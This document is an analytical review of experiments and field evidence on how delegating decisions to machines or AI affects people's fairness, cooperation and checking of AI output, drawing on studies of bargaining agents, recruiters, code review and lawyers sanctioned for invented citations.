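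De Melo and colleagues count both changes as greater fairness, because people who reject a lopsided offer are enforcing an equal split. But someone who rejects an offer in the ultimatum game also leaves the other player with nothing. In a fourth experiment, 96 people negotiated the sale of mobile phones with a buyer programmed to concede very little. Only 23% of those using an agent reached a deal, compared with 44% of those negotiating directly. The agent users' last demands were also higher, averaging 484 out of a possible 760 points, compared with 307.

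A seller might hold out because the buyer is being unfair or because she wants more for herself, and this experiment can't separate the two motives. Only the first experiment shows people giving something up for another person's benefit, and its effect was the smallest.

### Why deciding in advance might matter

The proposed explanation is that people programming an agent have to decide in advance how it should respond to every offer from 0 to 20, whereas someone who receives an offer of three tickets only has to decide whether three is better than nothing. To respond consistently, the programmers need a rule, and ideas about fairness provide one. They also have to consider the poor offers alongside the good ones, which may make it harder to justify accepting the poor ones.

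If this is right, the effect should appear without a machine. A third experiment, with 300 people, tested this by asking some participants to list their answers to every possible offer in advance, with no agent involved. They accepted unfair offers 46% of the time, compared with 45% for people who programmed an agent and 60% for people who played directly.

Unlike the experiments on cheating, this comparison separates the effect of using a machine from the effect of deciding in advance. It supports the explanation for people who responded to offers, but is less helpful for people who made them. They only had to tell the agent what to offer and did not have to plan for a range of cases, so something else may explain their slightly higher offers.

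Removing the immediate temptation to be selfish might be enough to make people fairer. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019), people programmed vehicles to be more cooperative than they would be if they drove themselves. The researchers concluded that programming made selfish short-term rewards less salient. The experiments involved 1,225 volunteers, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019).

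Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first of these experiments. Ninety-six Americans in groups of four played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish, but everyone does better if all cooperate. Participants chose whether to turn on the air conditioning when their simulated car stopped, and half of them made the choice in advance.

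People may be fairer when they program an agent because they consider every case or because the selfish reward tempts them less. An experiment could separate these explanations by displaying the selfish reward prominently while people program the agent. The display should make them more selfish if temptation matters, but it should make less difference if considering every case matters, as long as they still have to plan for all of them.

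Neither mechanism requires a change in felt responsibility. In the 2018 bargaining experiments, de Melo and colleagues measured how distant participants felt from the other player, but reported no ratings of responsibility. People who programmed an agent felt more distant (3.20 versus 2.70 on a 7-point scale) but still rejected more unfair offers. Cummings thought distance would weaken moral restraint, but here it did not make people more willing to accept whatever they were offered.

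### Results that point the other way

Programming an agent doesn't always make people fairer. In research by Grosz and colleagues, reviewed by de Melo and colleagues, people negotiating through an agent demanded more than people negotiating directly. In work by Elmalech, Sarne and Agmon, programming an agent brought people's decisions closer to the game-theory strategy for a player who cares only about winning. A study of a game about trust and revenge found no difference in trust but slightly more revenge when people programmed agents. Other studies found that agents behaved like the people who had programmed them.

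These findings are easier to reconcile if programming makes people think more but doesn't determine what they think about. The same person may spend the extra thought on what is fair in a simple game about dividing a prize, and on how to win in a complicated trading game. The tough demands in the phone negotiation could reflect either concern.

People may also think about the example they are setting. In Treiman, Ho and Kool's *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, participants accepted or rejected proposals in an ultimatum game and gave up some of their reward to train an AI to be fair. Like people programming an agent, they had a reason to treat each answer as part of a general policy.

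Machines can also make people more considerate without advance planning. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, 300 people in pairs drove robotic vehicles remotely, and automatic braking made them more likely to give way. The drivers still made choices as they went, so deciding in advance can't explain the change. The experiments also found that reciprocity could collapse, as the title indicates.

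### A target that everyone has to reach

In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) studied a game in which selfish players could lose their own money too. Six people each began with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, each player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared account. If the account reached 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90% chance that everyone lost everything.

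A player who contributes 2 units each round gives her fair share and keeps 20 if the group succeeds. One who contributes nothing keeps 40 if the others make up the difference. But if the group fails:

expected money = 0.1 × (40 − amount contributed)

The player who contributed nothing can then expect only 4 units. Whenever her fair share would have turned failure into success, contributing it was better for both her and the group.

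| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| Six people | 8 of 12 |
| Six agents that participants had chosen from five types | 13 of 15 |
| Six agents that participants had customised | 7 of 8 |
| Three people and three agents | 11 of 16 |

Groups did better when everyone delegated, but this could be chance. Comparing the people-only groups with the groups that chose among five agents gives a p-value of about 0.36, and combining both kinds of delegation lowers it only to about 0.20. The people-only groups also came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign participants to play or delegate.

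The choice of agents is more informative, and it shows that most people did not use an agent to free-ride. Among the 48 people who customised one, only 8% made an agent that never contributed. The most common single design, chosen by 31%, contributed 2 units every round. Another 41% made agents that contributed when the others were giving too little.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation acts as a commitment. People playing for themselves often began with a fair contribution and later gave less, perhaps for fear that others would take advantage of them. An agent followed its instructions, and its owner could watch but not interfere. This explanation is plausible, but simple prudence could also explain the result, since participants had to plan for all ten rounds and could see that failure would probably cost them everything.

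Delegation had drawbacks too. Earnings varied more between participants, and most people said they would rather play for themselves next time. In the mixed groups that failed, 80% of the human players believed the humans had contributed more than the agents, although the agents had contributed slightly more. That is only 15 people, but it suggests people can shift blame to machines even where the machines do no harm.

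### What differs between the games

The tasks in which people cheat through a machine differ from these games in several ways:

| Task | What people decide | Who loses if they are selfish | Behaviour with a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | Rules, examples or a vague goal | The researchers | Less honest, especially with a vague goal |
| Dividing money with a computer partner | A single choice | A recipient in the room | No clear change |
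| Bargaining through an agent | An offer, or an answer to every offer | The other player | Slightly higher offers, more rejections |
| Programming a vehicle | A choice made in advance | Everyone in the group | More cooperative |
| Reaching a shared target | Behaviour over ten rounds | Everyone in the group | Perhaps more successful |

Deciding in advance can't explain why some results were good and others bad, because people who wrote rules for reporting die rolls also had to plan for every case, and they were less honest than people who reported their own rolls. But a false report always earned them money and hurt nobody they could picture, whereas a selfish plan in the shared-target game could leave the person who made it with nothing.

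Research on human delegates suggests that the type of game matters more than whether the delegate is a machine. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite two experiments with human delegates. In one, by Gawn and Innes, people gave less in a dictator game when they could delegate the decision. In the other, by Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani, delegation increased contributions when a group had to reach a threshold. Results with machine delegates are similarly mixed.

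One way to test this would be to lower the risk in the shared-target game from 90% to 10%. A player who contributed nothing would then keep 36 units on average after a failure, compared with 20 if she paid her fair share. If delegation is beneficial because of the shared loss, many more people should choose an agent that never contributes. If planning ahead itself makes people cooperative, most should still choose an agent that pays its share. A second test would let owners overrule their agents halfway through, which should shrink the benefit if the commitment explanation is right.

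Researchers need to run a similar test on vague instructions. Bargainers had to specify an offer, so they knew exactly how much they were leaving for the other player. The research on cheating suggests that they would offer less if they instead set a dial between "fairness" and "profit". The recruiter might therefore be fairer if she wrote down how to treat each kind of applicant than if she judged files one by one, but asking the software for "the best people" might not make her fairer.

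People may also act more fairly when they can see who is affected. In the first bargaining experiment, participants offered 7.27 tickets to a person and 6.34 to an agent that represented a person, although someone stood to receive the tickets either way. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023), a study of 1,198 people, found that participants cared substantially more about a machine partner's earnings when they knew a human would receive them than when they knew nobody would. They showed only weak concern when they had no information about where the money went. Die-roll participants might therefore write more honest rules if they knew that every extra cent came out of another participant's pay.

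People may also apply different standards to a machine's behaviour. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) examines how socially appropriate people consider different ways of dividing money when a language model decides instead of its user. This matters for the idea that programming makes people rely on norms of fairness. If people think it is more acceptable for a model to be greedy on their behalf than to be greedy themselves, planning ahead could make them follow that norm and still leave the other person with less.

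Each of these experiments could include ratings of how responsible people feel, which would connect the results to the wider claim. The drone overseers with one working button felt less responsible but still made accurate decisions. A bargaining experiment could show whether the same is true when people have a reason to be selfish. If people who program an agent offer more than people who play directly, despite feeling less responsible for the division, then feeling less responsible is not enough to make people selfish.

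## Does the effect appear in real work?

People do skip checks on AI output in real work, sometimes with serious results. There is hardly any evidence that feeling less responsible is the cause, mainly because field researchers have rarely reported how responsible people felt.

Field evidence would have to include two things to support the claim. Someone has to observe careless or harmful conduct, and someone has to measure or vary felt responsibility. Most of the evidence covers only the conduct:

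| People studied | Evidence about conduct | Evidence about felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Professional recruiters | Recorded time, clicks and accuracy | They answered a question about it, but the paper doesn't report the answers |
| Developers at a software company | Records of who reviewed which code | None |
| Lawyers who filed invented citations | Findings by courts | What the lawyers said afterwards |
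| Frequent chatbot users | Their own reports of checking | None, only a rating of control |

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, reports an experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Dell'Acqua hired them through a freelance platform at their usual hourly rates (about $40 on average), plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The job advert came from a consultancy that said it was screening applicants for a large client. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey that tested people's mathematics, so he knew which decisions were right.

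The recruiters were randomly divided into four groups. One had no AI, and the other three had AI recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or practically always. The recruiters with AI knew how accurate it was, and practised with it on eight applications before the 32 that counted.

| Estimated average | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
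| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |

Recruiters spent about 11 seconds longer on each application with the worse AI than with the better one. Neither the number of clicks nor the share of correct decisions differed significantly. Recruiters did better with the worse AI only on a second measure, which also counted how confident they were, and that evidence was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

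HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* says that people in the experiment with better AI "moved faster and delegated more". They did so compared with people who had the worse AI, but they were not significantly faster than people who had no AI. The clearest effect on effort was that an unreliable AI slowed people down.

It also isn't obvious that more checking would have helped. In *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it, but they sometimes overruled it and were right only 74% of the time. Collins also notes that the instructions described the better AI more favourably, so the wording may have caused some of the difference in behaviour.

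The figures do contain one sign of carelessness. A recruiter decides correctly by following a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one, so:

correct decisions − recommendations followed = wrong recommendations rejected − wrong recommendations followed

For the better AI, the left side is close to zero, so recruiters followed about half of its mistakes. For the worse AI, it is about 22 points out of a possible 25, so they rejected about 95% of its mistakes. That is surprisingly good, given that their colleagues got only 72% of applications right without help. Either the worse AI's mistakes were easy to spot or the 53% figure is wrong, so the contrast needs confirming.

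After the task, recruiters rated how far they had "felt personally responsible" for their decisions, but the working paper reports no results for this question. The experiment therefore shows how AI quality affected recruiters' behaviour, but not whether felt responsibility contributed to that effect.

### How better AI can reduce effort without changing anyone's values

Dell’Acqua explains the behaviour with a model in which people care equally about being right throughout. In a simplified version, a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and checking always produces the correct decision but costs her C in effort. If she follows an AI that is right with probability P, she can expect P. She therefore checks when:

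1 − C > P

Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to someone using an AI, and the effort of checking the AI's answer reduces that by 0.2. If the AI is right 75% of the time, she can expect 0.80 from checking and 0.75 from following it, so she checks and is always right. If the AI is right 85% of the time, she can expect 0.85 from following it, so she stops checking and is wrong 15% of the time. Her decisions are less accurate with the better AI, although she values a correct decision as much as before and is better off overall.

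The simpler explanation is that recruiters responded to what the experimenters told them about the AI's accuracy. Feeling less responsible could also make a recruiter stop checking, as in the earlier checking rule, but the experimenters changed nothing that was meant to affect recruiters' responsibility.

Checking was less useful in the experiment than it is in the model. Real recruiters could not reliably find the right answer through effort, since those without AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time. A recruiter who knows she is wrong that often has a good reason to rely on an AI that is right 85% of the time.

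### Twice as much code to review

Software companies keep detailed records of how code is checked. A developer who wants to change a program submits a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews the change before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

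Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Human review did not keep up:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one human | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a human | about 39% | about 21% |
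| Approved by a human without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |

Workload explains much of this apparent growth in carelessness. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. The company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so part of the decline in human review resulted from its own policy.

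If developers felt that AI-written code was the AI's responsibility, they might review it less closely. He et al. compared pull requests labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Humans were no less likely to review the AI-written ones, and after the company set its goal they wrote about 9% more comments on them. This is evidence against the idea, but it isn't decisive. The AI-written changes may have drawn more comments because they were harder to understand, and a general loss of responsibility would not show up in this comparison because it would affect reviews of all code.

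Other research suggests that differences in review depend partly on who submits the code and how much there is. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a study of public AI research projects, found that humans typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may have produced it. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that developers may turn to AI reviewers because they have too many pull requests to review.

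### Whether few reverts mean careful review

When a change causes problems, developers can undo it with a revert. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if reviewers were letting through much more faulty code. The share that merged fell only gradually, from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't claim that it rules out harm.

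It also doesn't show that people reviewed carefully, because the revert rate depends on three things:

revert rate = share of changes with a serious fault × share of those faults that review misses × share of missed faults that someone later undoes

The revert rate can stay the same even if reviewers become more careless. As an invented example, suppose 4% of changes have a serious fault, reviewers miss half of these faults, and colleagues later notice and undo half of the missed ones. The revert rate is then 1%. If reviewers become careless and miss three quarters of the faults, but colleagues understand the code less well than before and undo only a third of the missed ones, the rate is still 1%. It is also 1% if reviewers miss three quarters and colleagues still undo half, but the AI writes code with a third fewer serious faults.

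Careless review could therefore be causing unnoticed damage, or causing little damage because the code or the automated reviewers have improved. Revert counts also leave out problems that build up slowly, such as code that is hard to maintain. He and colleagues estimate that pull requests that fixed bugs grew faster per developer than pull requests overall (2.6 times against 1.8 times), but they could not tell whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code.

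### Lawyers who were answerable and still did not check

Lawyers are an important test because they are formally answerable for everything they file. In July 2026, a California appeal court ruled that they must personally verify every legal authority they cite and can't delegate this duty (Daily Journal, *Another attorney sanctioned for failing to check AI-generated work*, 2026). Yet lawyers keep filing citations and quotations that AI invented. *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), a US federal appeals court ruling, cites a database that had recorded 239 such cases involving American lawyers by February 2026.

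The lawyer in *Fletcher* filed a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. She first blamed public copies of the cases, saying she had thought they were reliable. When the judges asked directly, she admitted using AI but said it had only helped her organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs, which the judges did not believe. She never explained how she had verified the brief's factual claims, so they concluded that she hadn't, and fined her $2,500. Because the court found her explanation about trusting her sources misleading, it is poor evidence of why she did not check.

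A partner at the law firm Butler Snow was more open about his conduct. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a 2025 Alabama case, he used ChatGPT to find support for a legal position he believed was well established, according to the ABA Journal's *AI-hallucinated cases end up in more court filings*. If he was sure of the law, he may have thought that checking the citations would change little. A news report in the AI Incident Database says he told the judge that he had known the limits on using AI and had not followed the firm's policy, and asked her not to punish his colleagues. She held three of the five lawyers who had signed the motion responsible but did not sanction the firm, according to the ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*.

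*From Hallucination to Sanctions* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a New York trademark case in which a lawyer filed a brief citing 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. He said he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but he never checked the citations himself. After the court warned him, he filed another brief that cited an invented case. The three reviews could mean he wanted to catch errors and trusted the AI to find them. The judge thought he either knew the citations were unsound or had avoided finding out, and entered a default judgment against his client.

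None of these lawyers is reported to have said that the AI was the one responsible. This is weak evidence against the claim, because blaming software is a bad defence for someone with a personal duty to check, and accepting blame may lead to a milder penalty. They were also speaking after someone had found the errors, and a lawyer who feels fully responsible in front of a judge may have given little thought to responsibility when filing the brief.

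People can also accept responsibility for work they had little chance to check. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a Delaware case in which a local lawyer took responsibility for the errors in a brief he said he had received at the last minute. The judge found that he too had broken professional rules, but fined only the other two lawyers.

These cases can't show how much being held responsible helps, because lawyers who check their citations don't appear in them. Without the threat of sanctions, lawyers might file many more invented citations.

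### Everyday chatbot users

Most people who use chatbots don't have a judge or reviewer checking their work. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people, of whom 67% used chatbots daily and 70% were students. About two thirds agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it. When asked what they always verify, 68% chose factual content and 48% chose work-related output.

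People who trusted chatbots more did not report checking less (correlation 0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). Pyae suggests that checking can become a routine, like proofreading, that people keep up even when they trust the tool. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, however, people who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look things up.

The measures may explain the difference. Yazan and colleagues recorded the pages people visited, whereas Pyae asked one general question about checking and one about trust. People may overstate how often they check because it sounds responsible. Pyae's correlation is also sensitive to five participants who gave the same answer to every question. Without them, it became −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04, so trust could still make a modest difference to checking.

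The survey measured how much control people felt they had, but not how responsible they felt. Those who felt less in control were about as likely to say they checked as those who felt more in control (the correlation was 0.06). This is some evidence against the idea that a weaker sense of agency makes people careless, but it has the same weaknesses.

None of this research shows whether employees who use AI become more willing to break rules or hurt others. Researchers could survey employees about their AI use, their misconduct and their moral disengagement, meaning the ways people excuse conduct they would normally condemn. A single survey couldn't show which came first. In a diary study, researchers could question the same people every day and see whether misconduct followed days when they had used AI and felt less responsible. But people hide misconduct, and those who admit one failing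 may be more willing to admit others, which would make the failings look connected.

### Why the effect could be larger or smaller at work

Participants in experiments usually have little to lose, so people who face real penalties at work should check more than they do. If checking is clearly worth the effort, someone who feels slightly less responsible will probably still do it. But penalties matter only if people expect their mistakes to be discovered. The other side's lawyers can look up a citation and find that it doesn't exist, while a recruiter who rejects a good applicant on an AI's advice will probably never learn of the mistake. The effect could therefore be larger in hiring than in law. The penalty can also fall on someone else, as it did on the client in the trademark case.

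Repetition may make people less careful. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with the worse AI spent about 12 seconds longer on each application than unaided recruiters in the first half of the main task, but only about 8 seconds longer in the second. This happened within about an hour, so the decline could be much greater over months of real work. But their accuracy did not fall, so they may just have learned to work faster. People in real jobs may also learn from embarrassing mistakes.

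A heavy workload makes careless checking more likely, but it may also mean that responsibility explains less of the carelessness. The software reviewers had twice as many pull requests as before, and someone without time to read them all will skip some however responsible she feels. But responsibility could also matter more under a heavy workload, because people who are already close to skipping a check might skip it if they felt even slightly less responsible.

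Experts can spot more errors, so they should gain more from checking. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the worse AI raised the accuracy of experienced recruiters by about 3 points and hardly helped the others. The perfect AI helped experienced recruiters less than the others (11 points against 17), probably because they overruled it when they shouldn't have. The groups were small, and the paper doesn't report whether the differences between them were significant. Professionals may also feel more responsible to begin with. That could protect them, or it could mean their sense of responsibility has further to fall when they use AI.

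People in experiments know someone is watching them, which may make them more careful than they would be alone. At work, an employer can often see whether someone approved a piece of work but not how closely they checked it. The software company recorded every approval, yet reviewers approved about twice as many changes without comment.
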